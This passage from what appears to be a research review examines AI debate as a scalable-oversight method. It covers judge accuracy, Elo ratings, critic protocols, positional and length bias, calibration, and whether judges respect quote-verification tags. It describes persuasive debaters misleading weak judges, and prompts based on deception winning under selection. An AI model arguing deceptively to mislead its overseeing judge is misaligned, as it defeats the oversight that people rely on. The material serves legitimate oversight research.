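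The main method was best-of-N sampling. The scoring model, which had no access to the story, was given each candidate argument alongside a placeholder for the other side: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The candidate's rating was the probability the model assigned to the debater's answer. In one published example, one candidate scored 99.98% and another 95.4%, so the debater used the first.

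They then measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two debaters' ratings gives the expected share of debates that the first will win:

expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁) ÷ 400))

Here E₁ and E₂ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give a predicted win rate of 50%, and a lead of 200 points gives about 76%. The tournament's 20 debaters debated 291 questions, and each debater argued both sides so that none benefited from being assigned the easier answer. Khan and colleagues used a Swiss format, in which each debater meets others of similar standing, because having every debater meet every other would have cost too much. They then chose the ratings that best fitted the results. On a scale where the basic version of Claude 2.1 scored zero, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling scored 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with the same sampling scored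 −60, averaged over three judges.

These ratings can be calculated without an answer key because they depend only on which debater the judge preferred. To see how persuasiveness relates to truth, the researchers gave each debater two ratings, one for debates in which it argued for the correct answer and one for debates in which it argued for the wrong answer. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

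The advantage determines how accurate the judge is when two copies of a debater debate each other. If a model's rating is 200 points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one, the judge should pick the copy with the correct answer 76% of the time. Khan and colleagues checked this relationship on a separate set of 400 questions and found that accuracy rose strongly with the debaters' overall ratings. It also rose with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, although GPT-4-Turbo had selected the arguments, so the trend was not just a result of tailoring arguments to one judge. However, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were less accurate when a different version of GPT-4 scored the candidate arguments.

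In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, because best-of-N sampling helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the correct one. Suppose that before sampling, the judge believes 85% of correct consultants and 75% of incorrect ones. It rejects the other 25% of incorrect consultants, so its accuracy is (85 + 25) ÷ 2 = 55%. If sampling raises the shares it believes to 90% and 88%, accuracy falls to 51%, even though both kinds of consultant have become more convincing. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made models good at defending correct answers, so sampling had more room to improve their defence of wrong ones.

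The debate results do not show that persuasion in general leads to truth. The choice of model had the largest effect on a debater's rating, but stronger models also read the story better and quoted it more accurately, so some of the trend may come from choosing better evidence rather than arguing better. Sampling had diminishing returns, since GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing when the number of samples, N, rose from 16 to 32.

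In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found a weaker version of the trend when they rated five debaters on single-round debates judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, debaters again did better when arguing for the correct answer. On the hidden-text tasks, stronger debaters made the judge somewhat more accurate, and their advantage when arguing for the correct answer was slightly larger. On tasks with nothing hidden, the debaters differed less in skill and the judge's accuracy varied little. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding may not generalise well beyond the QuALITY stories. Their rating formula uses 500 instead of 400, so a 200-point lead means a win rate of about 72% rather than 76%, and the two studies' ratings are not directly comparable.

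Elo ratings are also a better guide than accuracy for refining the debaters' instructions. Khan and colleagues sometimes saw accuracy rise because debaters with the wrong answer had begun to concede. A judge can score 100% on such debates without any skill, but the method would fail with a model that did not concede. A debater's Elo rating falls when it concedes, so the ratings reveal the problem.

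### Settings that help the judge

The two studies tried several inexpensive ways to improve verdicts, and they disagree about some of them.

| Setting | Khan and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| More rounds | No gain for GPT-4-Turbo; GPT-3.5-Turbo worse after two | No significant difference between one and three |
| Best-of-N sampling for debaters | Higher ratings and higher accuracy | Higher ratings at N = 4, but no clear change in accuracy |
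| Example debates in the judge's prompt | Up to 6 points more for GPT-4-Turbo; no gain for GPT-3.5-Turbo | No significant gain from six examples |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | Part of the voting method below | No effect, or lower accuracy |
| Majority vote over repeated verdicts | 4 points more for GPT-4-Turbo | No test |
| Questions from the judge | Lower accuracy for every model judge | No test |

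Khan and colleagues used three rounds so that debaters could criticise their opponent in the second and defend themselves in the third. The GPT-3.5-Turbo judge did worse in longer debates, apparently because it could not weigh the arguments in a longer transcript. But in consultancy, more rounds made the judge more accurate, possibly because asking questions made it less likely to accept the consultant's claims.

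Later evidence suggests that short debates are not best for every weak judge. In their 2026 work on training with debate, Kenton and colleagues weakened a judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. It could then hardly solve the problems itself, and extra turns of debate helped it more than they helped the normal judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble following a long argument, while the newer judge was a capable model that was prevented from working out the answer in writing. A longer debate may help a judge that can follow it but cannot solve the problem alone.

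Differences in method could explain the disagreement about best-of-N sampling. Khan and colleagues chose among up to 32 candidates, scored by the same model they used as their main judge. Kenton and colleagues chose among only four, which the debater's own model compared directly. They had no access to the probabilities that the earlier method used, and they thought it more principled to compare real arguments with each other than with a placeholder. Choosing from fewer candidates, without tailoring them to the judge, would plausibly have a smaller effect.

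**Written reasoning.** Asking a model to reason before answering, known as chain of thought, usually helps with hard problems, so Kenton and colleagues were surprised that it did not help their judges. They suggest that a weak judge may follow its own poor reasoning over the debaters' better arguments. In the 2026 experiment, the judge was much less reliable without written reasoning. That judge could use its reasoning to check mathematical work, which is impossible when the facts are in a story the judge cannot read. Whether to allow written reasoning probably depends on whether the judge has something to work out, and it is easy to test both ways.

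GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate when it judged each debate three times, with some randomness in its output, and the majority verdict decided. This removed 19% of its errors, and more than three votes brought no further improvement. If the three verdicts were independent and each had a 76% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 85% of the time, a gain of nine points. The actual gain was four points, which suggests that the judge often repeats the same mistake, and voting cannot correct that. In consultancy, voting reduced accuracy by up to half a point.

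In 2026, Carro and colleagues found even less benefit from combining judges. They formed panels of three to seven models, which either voted or discussed the debate, and no arrangement significantly improved the group's accuracy. Their debates had no hidden text or verified quotes, and they combined verdicts from separate judges instead of repeated verdicts from one, so the results do not contradict the earlier ones. But they suggest that adding judges does not reliably improve accuracy.

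GPT-4-Turbo improved when its prompt contained two to four earlier debates with the correct answers, but more than four brought little or no further benefit. GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate as the number of examples grew. The examples also make each prompt much longer and, unlike voting, require an answer key for some questions.

**Questions from the judge.** Letting the judge question the debaters lowered the accuracy of every model judge that Khan and colleagues tried. GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions for all of them, so the drop can't be explained by weaker judges asking poor questions. Elasky and colleagues found no significant effect in a preliminary test with a newer model and dropped the feature. On this evidence, a model judge does better reading a finished debate than questioning the debaters.

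Kenton and colleagues also let the second debater see the first one's argument before replying, but this made no significant difference. The two studies also disagree about how to handle a judge's preference for the first or second answer, a problem that needs its own tests.

### When a weak judge gains without hidden text

The mixed results of 2024 did not show why debate helps some weak judges and not others when nothing is hidden from them. Elasky and colleagues investigated this in 2026 with newer models. On their programming and logic tasks, the stronger model proposed a solution, and a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

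They measured verdicts by macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores. A judge that approves everything can have high accuracy if most solutions are correct, but its macro-F1 will be low because it catches no errors. The table also shows how often the judge checked the solution for itself in the cases it judged correctly.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic | Judge's rate of checking, without and with the critic |
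|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points | 99% and 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% and 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 | 100% and 100% |

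Whether a pair gained depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at recognising right and wrong solutions, not on the difference in their ability to solve the problems. The first two pairs on code had almost the same difference in solving ability, about nine percentage points, yet only the first gained. In the two pairs that did not gain, the critic and judge were about equally good at recognising right and wrong solutions, so the critic could add little.

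It also mattered whether the judge checked the critic's objections. The gpt-oss judge tended to summarise them instead, and it checked the solution far less often than it did without a critic. There were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show which matters more. The first pair's gain also fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

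When the critic helped, it mainly reduced the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved, by 7 to 10 percentage points. The share of correct solutions that the judge rejected changed little. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the later replies left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs, which fits the earlier finding that extra rounds added little on the QuALITY stories.

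These experiments involved no hidden text or verified quotes, and Elasky and colleagues warn that their test does not transfer neatly to debates with assigned sides. Still, their results suggest one reason the hidden-text results are so much better. A debater who has read the story almost certainly knows more about the answer than a judge who has not, and the program that verifies quotes does some of the judge's checking. The design of the reading test may therefore meet two conditions that otherwise depend on the abilities of the weak judge and its critic.

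Carro and colleagues also hid nothing from the judge in their debates about scientific developments, and their results show how little room there may be for a gain. As a judge, GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time before reading the debates and 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 85.3% and fell to 78.9%. A persuasive wrong argument can lower the accuracy of a judge that already knows most of the answers more than that of a judge that is guessing.

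### Letting the stronger models settle their disagreement

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that a weak judge should have to decide between two experts. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, they let the stronger models try to agree first. Two different models answer an expert-level exam question independently. If they disagree, each looks for the crux, the premise or step on which their arguments diverge, and then decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's. After up to five turns, the judge reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

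The researchers used two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, and two pairs of stronger models. They kept only questions on which exactly one model in a pair was right at the start, 620 in all.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better of the two stronger models, with no judge | 64.6% |

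One of the two proposed answers was always right, so a judge could score 50% by picking one at random, and debate did no better. Its 30-point gain over the judge alone came from narrowing several options to two, and the arguments seem to have contributed nothing on average. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, models and question set.

In a further comparison with one pair of models, it helped the weakest judges most, beating debate by 6.3 points, but debate was ahead by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Jiang and colleagues explain that a weak judge can more easily accept a well-explained agreement than decide a dispute, while a stronger judge can learn from the dispute.

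However, the weak judge had almost no effect on the result. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed, so its accuracy was essentially theirs. They sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and the judge did not catch it. Accepting the better model's original answer would have been slightly more accurate than the whole procedure.

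Jiang and colleagues assume that the stronger models are trying to find the truth, and acknowledge that the method does not protect against dishonest ones. Debate is meant for cases where that assumption may be false. Their result shows that honest experts can help a weak judge more by working together, not that the judge can supervise them. The judge could read the whole question, and no program verified the evidence, so the poor result for debate does not apply to the hidden-text test.

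### The missing test with current models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the hidden-text test with current frontier models. The most recent study to use the QuALITY stories in this way seems to be *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025), which used small and medium-sized models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers improved the debaters by changing their instructions, without changing the models. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as appeals to reason, authority or emotion. In each of 20 generations, they held a tournament, discarded the lower-rated half and had a model write variations on the rest.

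Prompts with higher Elo ratings also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89 in one experiment. This supports the earlier trend only weakly, because the experiment used the smallest model and ten questions, and included a group of prompts that the researchers had deliberately kept bad for comparison. Including very poor debaters makes a strong correlation easier to obtain. In another run, prompts based on deception overtook those based on reason in the last two generations, which suggests that the relationship between winning and truth may not hold under continued selection. The researchers don't mention a quotation check in their method, so a deceptive debater may have been free to invent evidence.

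The 2024 figures are therefore still the best available for verified evidence and a weak judge, but they describe old models. Newer debaters may find better passages, which would help the judge, but they may also explain away damaging ones more convincingly. A newer judge is also more likely to have seen these public-domain stories in training, so its naive baseline could be well above 50%. Anyone repeating the test would have to measure all three accuracies again for the same judge, preferably on stories written after its training ended.

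## Testing and correcting for answer position, length and overconfidence

A judge that cannot read the story should base its verdict on the evidence the debaters show it. Model judges also respond to which answer comes first and how long the arguments are, and they are often very confident in wrong verdicts. These errors can distort measurements of how much debate helps, so experimenters need to test for them before trusting a judge's accuracy.

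### The swap test

To test for positional bias, the experimenter shows the judge the same transcript twice, the second time with answers A and B swapped along with their arguments. The arguments themselves stay the same, so a judge that relies only on their content will pick the same answer both times.

Let p₁ be the judge's accuracy when the correct answer comes first, and p₂ its accuracy when the correct answer comes second. Then:

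order-balanced accuracy = (p₁ + p₂) ÷ 2

positional preference = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ 2

Suppose a judge scores 90% when the correct answer comes first and 62% when it comes second. Its order-balanced accuracy is 76%, and its positional preference is 14 percentage points, half the difference between the two scores. A positive preference means that the judge favours the first answer. An experimenter who always put the correct answer in the same position would report either 90% or 62% for the same judge and debates, depending on the position chosen.

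Testing only one order can also distort the comparison between protocols. Suppose the same model, as a naive judge, scores 52% when the correct answer comes first and 44% when it comes second, or 48% on average. Averaged over both orders, debate's gain is 28 points. If the correct answer always came first, the gain would appear to be 38 points, because the judge favors the first answer more strongly in debate.

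The experimenter can measure a judge's preference for the first answer without knowing which answers are correct. When every transcript is shown with the answers in both orders, a judge with no preference picks the first answer half the time. The judge in the example picks it 64% of the time, which is 14 percentage points more.

A related measure, the flip rate, is the share of transcripts on which the judge's chosen answer changes after the swap. The example judge is wrong on 10% of transcripts in one order and 38% in the other. Its flip rate is 28% if it gets all of that 10% wrong in both orders, and 48% if it gets no transcript wrong in both. A judge with no overall preference for either position can still have a high flip rate if it favours the first answer in some debates and the second in others.

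Some verdict changes are unrelated to answer order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that two judge models changed some verdicts between identical runs, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. A careful tester therefore also has the model judge each transcript twice in the same order, and attributes to position only the additional changes that occur when the order is swapped.

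The program that records the verdicts can also create a false preference. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe a debate experiment in which their program recorded A whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. They had not kept the raw responses, so they could not find out how often this happened. Recording unreadable verdicts separately avoids the problem.

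### Position in the 2024 debates

Khan and colleagues ran the swap test on their 47 shared questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest positional bias under every protocol. GPT-4-Turbo's bias was similar to that of the human judges, except in the naive condition, where the humans were more biased. Khan and colleagues suggest that less capable models may guess when they cannot weigh the arguments. The paper's main accuracy figures average both orders, so a preference for one position does not inflate GPT-4-Turbo's 76% accuracy in debate.

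They also measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence when moving the answers changed its verdict. They expected it to be near 50% in these cases, because the judge presumably had little idea which answer was right. Its average confidence was lower in these cases, but in a quarter of them it remained above 98%. The researchers would have preferred to use GPT-4-Base, a version without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, because they expected its confidence to be more accurate. But it always chose answer A, so its verdicts were useless.

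Their measure of confidence may have exaggerated the model's overconfidence. They told the model to answer only "A" or "B" and compared the probabilities it gave to those two letters as its first token. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that some models would begin with an explanation despite the instruction, so comparing the two letters at that point records a verdict before the model has reached one.

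Villuri and colleagues found 924 pairs of responses on which a judge would not have begun with a verdict unless forced to. When it was forced to, swapping the order of the responses flipped its verdict on 89.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.5% when it could write out its reasoning first. Of the 829 forced flips, 827 favoured whichever response came first. But forcing an immediate verdict changed the judges' accuracy by less than one point in seven of ten conditions, so an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would probably miss this effect.

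All the affected judges were small Qwen3 models, and the shortcut made almost no difference for the two other models tested. Nobody has measured its effect on GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues mention that "A" or "B" was rarely missing from GPT-4-Turbo's five most probable first tokens, which suggests that it usually followed the instruction. GPT-4-Base may not have, and its constant choice of A looks much like the forced verdicts in the later study.

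Even the labels on the answers can affect how often a judge flips. When Villuri and colleagues let Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning wherever it did not begin with a verdict, it flipped on 51% of pairs labelled X and Y, 70% of those labelled A and B, and 78% of those labelled 1 and 2. The swap test should therefore use the same labels and method of reading verdicts as the main experiment.

### One order or both

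Khan and colleagues recommend judging every debate with the answers in both orders. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that judges often had a positional bias, which was greater in debate than in other protocols. But judging both orders did not significantly change mean accuracy and only slightly reduced its variance. They concluded that randomising which answer comes first is enough, and this needs half as many judgements.

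The two studies differed in how they chose a single order. Khan and colleagues told Kenton and colleagues privately that they always put the correct answer first when they judged only one order. Kenton and colleagues put it first or second at random. In the invented example, Khan and colleagues' single-order method would measure p₁, or 90%, and judging both orders would lower the figure to 76%. A random order already gives (p₁ + p₂) ÷ 2 on average, so adding the other order should leave the mean at 76%. Both findings are therefore what we would expect from a judge with a strong positional bias.

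To reverse the order, Khan and colleagues kept each debate and changed only how they presented it, whereas Kenton and colleagues generated a new debate. A verdict in Kenton and colleagues' test might therefore change because the arguments had changed. Their method can still reveal an average preference for one position, but it cannot show whether the verdict on a particular transcript depends on the order.

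Neither approach removes the bias from the judge. Kenton and colleagues recorded the average position of the chosen answer, counting the first as 1 and the second as 2. A judge with no position preference averages 1.5, and the invented judge, which picks the first answer 64% of the time, averages 1.36. Judging both orders left this average unchanged, as expected, because the judge was still responding to position. Balancing the order only stops the preference from helping one answer more often than the other.

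For measuring accuracy, the choice between one answer order and both depends mainly on how much computation each needs. Suppose the invented judge changes its answer on 38% of transcripts when the order is swapped. With 128 questions, the number in each of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 3.8 points with one random order and 2.6 with both. Using 256 questions in one random order takes as many verdicts as using 128 in both, and gives almost the same precision, 2.7 points. But new questions need new debates, which take a lot of computation when the debater generates 16 versions of every argument. In that case, swapping the answers in existing transcripts improves precision with less computation.

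Randomising the order is not enough when the verdict on an individual debate matters. The invented judge's verdict would flip with the order on 38% of debates, and an experimenter who shows it each debate in only one order can't tell which ones these are. Judging every debate in both orders identifies them, so the experimenter can set them aside. The judge would then be right on about 92% of the remaining debates, but more than a third of all debates would have no verdict.

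Some evidence from outside debate supports setting flipped verdicts aside. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judge models compared pairs of responses for which the researchers knew the better one. The judges' original verdicts were right on 60–69% of pairs where the verdict stayed the same after the order of the responses was swapped, and on 47–51% of pairs where it flipped. A result near 50% for flipped verdicts is almost inevitable if the better response is equally likely to come first or second, since exactly one of the two conflicting verdicts is right. The 60–69% figure is more informative because it shows that stable verdicts are still often wrong. The researchers could also predict flips from a judge's internal activations during a single run, which might make the second judgement unnecessary when the experimenter has access to those activations.

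### When one debater has the last word

The swap test works on Khan and colleagues' debates because both debaters write at the same time. In a sequential debate, the second debater answers the first within each round, so swapping their order would put a reply before the argument it answers.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues compared sequential and simultaneous debates on 145 questions without an agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. Four models debated each other, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In the sequential format, the judge favoured the second debater significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. The exception was o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest and weakest debaters in the simultaneous format.

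This advantage may come from a stronger case rather than the position of the text, because the second debater has an extra chance to attack and its final argument goes unanswered. The experiment also cannot show whether the judge became less accurate, because the questions have no correct answers. Kenton and colleagues found that the format did not significantly affect accuracy, which is compatible with a strong advantage for the second debater. If the correct answer comes second half the time, the advantage helps the correct answer as often as it hurts it.

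Speaking first can also be an advantage in a different kind of debate. In *When Order Matters* (2026), agents spoke in turn and chose the answer by majority vote, with no separate judge. A strong agent speaking before two weaker ones had 21 percentage points more influence on the answer than one speaking after them. The earlier speaker could change what the later ones thought, whereas in Carro and colleagues' experiment only the judge's opinion counted. Experimenters therefore cannot assume a direction for the bias and subtract it. In a sequential debate, they can run the debate again with the other debater opening, or choose the opener at random. Simultaneous arguments avoid the problem altogether.

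### Position in newer judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, the broadest recent measurement of position bias, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models, the newest from March 2026, on pairs of chatbot answers shown in both orders. Positional preference ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.4 points and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 4.5. Frontier and reasoning models generally had less bias than small, cheap ones, but GPT-5.4 still scored 8.3 points. Models from the same family can also differ greatly, as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 12.5 points compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.2.

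Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B each gave almost the same verdicts when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, with a reliability score above 0.95. Repetition alone cannot reveal positional bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent. For the same reason, a majority vote over repeated verdicts helps only if the votes cover both answer orders.

Yang and colleagues found a similar difference between small and large models on a set of short comparisons designed to mislead judges. The flip rate was 32% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12–15% for a series of much more capable MiniMax models. Among eight judges, the more accurate ones flipped less often (correlation −0.96).

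Some other tasks produce far more flips. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose the better of two summaries, and their flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. By contrast, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options in a law-school admission test changed only 0.5–6.2% of frontier models' answers. Those models were answering questions rather than judging, and could usually work out the answer. Position probably matters most when a model has little other basis for choosing, as when two summaries are about equally good.

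The closest recent match to a debate is a legal experiment in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). It gave 20 judge set-ups the facts of 15 cases that had divided real appeal judges, with one written argument for each party. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts, depending on the set-up.

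Suttle and Lillis also measured how often each model repeated its most common verdict when it saw the facts without arguments. This gives a rough idea of how many verdicts would differ between the two runs by chance alone. For example, if a model gives its most common verdict 92% of the time, two independent runs should disagree in about 8–15% of cases, depending on how its inconsistency is spread across the cases. The last column of the table gives this range for four judges.

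| Judge | Verdicts changed by reversing the order | Verdicts for the first party | Changes expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (larger reasoning budget) | 11% | 51% | 8–15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger reasoning budget) | 18% | 44% | 3–6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 12–21% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 58% | 51% | 28–40% |

Chance could explain all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes of verdict, but probably not all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Adding arguments might itself make a model less consistent, though. Mistral Small clearly favoured the second party. GPT-5-nano had almost no overall preference, yet it changed its verdict more than half the time, which is more often than a judge tossing a coin would. Experimenters therefore need to measure the flip rate as well as the average preference.

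Positional bias has therefore shrunk in many of the most capable models, though not all, and it can still be large when the two sides are closely matched. This improvement may help little in debate, where the judge is often a deliberately weaker model and the wrong answer is meant to be tempting. None of these recent studies tested a judge that saw verified quotes from a text but not the text itself, so they don't show how large the bias now is in that setting.

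### Length

Khan and colleagues became concerned about length while trying to improve their debaters. Revising an argument in response to criticism made it more persuasive but also longer, so they could not tell whether the revised content or the added length had persuaded the judge.

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of argument length in a tournament of six debaters on 291 questions. Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo each entered in three versions, told to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Debaters with higher word targets earned notably higher Elo ratings from the GPT-4-Turbo judge. Khan and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards longer arguments, even when they are worse. The tournament alone does not establish that, because a 300-word argument can also contain more quotations and answer more objections. It does show that debaters need similar word limits for their ratings to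 be a good measure of their skill.

Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt asked for, so the researchers rejected any argument shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. They generated three candidates for every argument they needed, so that enough would fall within the limits. When too few did, they shortened ones that were too long. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues only told debaters to stay within 150 words.

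The limits still allow one argument to be about twice as long as its rival. Best-of-N sampling could exploit this if the scoring model shares the judge's bias toward length and keeps choosing the longest candidate. GPT-4-Turbo's arguments stayed close to the 100-word target, but debaters that revised their drafts tended to write more. Comparing the average lengths of winning and losing arguments would be an easy further check, though longer arguments may win because they contain better evidence.

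Recent studies suggest that judges' preference for longer answers has become much weaker, at least in ordinary comparisons. For all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011, or practically zero. This includes Qwen 3 8B, which had the strongest positional bias. Norman and colleagues contrast these results with the large effects reported in 2023.

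This correlation comes from answers that differed in quality as well as length, so it could miss a length preference if another difference offset it. Yang and colleagues tested length more directly by adding the same harmless, generic padding to responses. Their measure of bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so padding affected the stronger judges much less but still had some effect.

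The same test would be easy to adapt to debate. The experimenter could add a sentence containing no evidence to one side's argument, have the transcript judged again, and then do the same for the other side. If verdicts move towards whichever side has the extra sentence, the word limits need to be tighter. Until someone runs this test with current judges and hidden texts, there is little reason to drop the limits, which have almost no downside.

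### Overconfidence

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, an experimenter groups verdicts by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If 80 of 100 verdicts given with 95% confidence are correct, the judge is overconfident by 15 percentage points at that level. Plotting accuracy against confidence for all the groups produces a calibration curve.

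Khan and colleagues drew such curves for GPT-4-Turbo, using the transcripts that their human judges had read. They converted the log probabilities *a* and *b*, which the model assigned to the letters A and B, into a single figure:

confidence in answer A = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in both debate and consultancy, whether or not a human judge asked questions. Human judges tended to be underconfident in debate. The model was better calibrated in debates where a human had asked questions, but Khan and colleagues think this is because the model could read those questions. A person's questions often reveal which answer they favor, so the improvement may not carry over to a model that judges alone.

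A confidence threshold keeps only the verdicts the judge is surest about and sends the rest to someone else. Khan and colleagues measured how accurate the kept verdicts were as they raised the threshold. Debate was more accurate than consultancy whatever share of verdicts they kept. But accuracy was not high even when they kept only a small share, especially in consultancy. This was because the judge was also very confident in many of its wrong verdicts, so a threshold cannot make a misled consultancy judge reliable.

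Overconfidence is easy to correct if it is consistent. Using questions with known answers, the experimenter can learn that this judge is right only about 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and adjust later figures to match. But lowering all the figures does not change which verdicts rank highest, so it cannot improve the accuracy of those that pass the threshold. To improve that accuracy, the judge needs to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

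The swap test can supply some of this missing information. Suppose a judge gives an answer a probability of 99% when it comes first and 2% when it comes second. Each figure alone looks confident, but their average is 50.5%, which correctly shows that the judge cannot tell whether the answer is right. Averaging the two orders would deal with the highly confident flips that Khan and colleagues found. It would not help with a judge that is confidently wrong in both orders, for instance because it relies too heavily on an unverified quote.

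There is less recent evidence about calibration than about position and length. Yang and colleagues list calibration as an aspect of reliability that their tests do not cover, and the other recent studies of position and length mostly examine verdicts rather than confidence. GPT-4-Turbo's calibration curves from 2024 still seem to be the most relevant evidence for a model judging debates about hidden texts. Producing such curves for a current frontier model may require a different method because, as Villuri and colleagues note, developers of these models do not expose the token probabilities needed for the calculation. An experimenter could ask the judge to state its confidence, or could count how often it gives the same verdict across repeated runs. Counting repeated verdicts is a poor substitute if every run presents the answers in the same order, because a judge with a strong positional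 bias will then appear certain.

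## Testing whether the judge weighs evidence or its appearance

A quotation check is only useful if the judge acts on its results. One judge might ignore the tags and believe anything that looks like a quotation. Another might favour whichever debater has more verified quotes, without considering the content of those quotes. Either judge could still be fairly accurate, because the debater with the correct answer usually has better material to quote. To find out what a judge is responding to, an experimenter has to change the transcript and see whether the verdict changes.

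### How the first judges treated the tags

Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to. They call this sycophancy, a word researchers more often use for a model's habit of agreeing with its user. Under their first set of instructions, the judge believed unverified quotes just as much as verified ones. It therefore underused the verification tags, giving verified quotes too little credit and unverified ones too much.

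They showed this by editing transcripts of debates on 150 questions. They either removed the tags or relabelled one debater's verified quotes as unverified, without changing the wording. A judge that uses the tags should become less accurate when the correct debater's quotes are relabelled, and more accurate when the incorrect debater's are. With the early instructions, accuracy was about the same in every version.

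Khan and colleagues then rewrote the instructions to explain the tags more explicitly and added advice for the judge's reasoning stage. The published version warns the judge three times against trusting anything unverified, the last time just before it answers. With stricter instructions, accuracy was high when the incorrect debater's quotes were relabelled as unverified and low when the correct debater's were. The relabelled quotes were all genuine, so a strict judge will also discount good evidence that the program wrongly rejects.

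The program that checks quotations can therefore work perfectly and still have no effect on the verdict. Anyone who builds such a program needs to repeat this test with their own judge, because the same instructions may not work for another model. Khan and colleagues found that improvements to the debaters' instructions did not always carry over from Claude to GPT-4-Turbo.

### Separating the tag from the content

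A judge that merely counted verified quotes would also pass the relabelling test. Other edits are needed to distinguish counting from weighing the evidence.

| Change to the transcript | Judge that ignores the tags | Judge that counts verified quotes | Judge that weighs the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel one side's verified quotes as unverified | No change | Turns against that side | Turns against that side |
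| Remove all the tags | No change | Less accurate | Less accurate |
| Add a genuine but irrelevant verified quote to one side | May favour that side | Favours that side | No change |
| Split one side's verified quote into several | May favour that side | Favours that side | No change |

Khan and colleagues report tests in which they relabelled or removed the tags, but none in which they added or split quotes. Their results therefore show that a judge with strict instructions responds to the tags, but not whether it also considers what the quotes say.

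The invented story about Marten, who stays behind to wait for his sister, illustrates the missing tests. The debater who claims that Marten fears the ship could add the verified quote "The pilot held the hatch", which has no bearing on why he stays. If the judge then sides with that debater more often, it is responding to the presence of a quote. The experimenter should also try the same words as ordinary prose without tags, since a longer argument might be more persuasive in itself.

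For the splitting test, the other debater could quote Marten's whole speech, including "he said", as one verified quote in one version, and present "I gave my sister my word" and "and she's still at the north dome" as two verified quotes in another. Both versions give the judge the same information, but the second has twice as many tags.

These edits should affect one side at a time. Suppose an irrelevant quote raises a judge's accuracy from 76% to 81% when the correct debater uses it and lowers it to 71% when the incorrect debater does. An experimenter who added the quote to a randomly chosen side would still measure an average of 76% and miss the effect, just as randomizing the answer order hides a positional bias.

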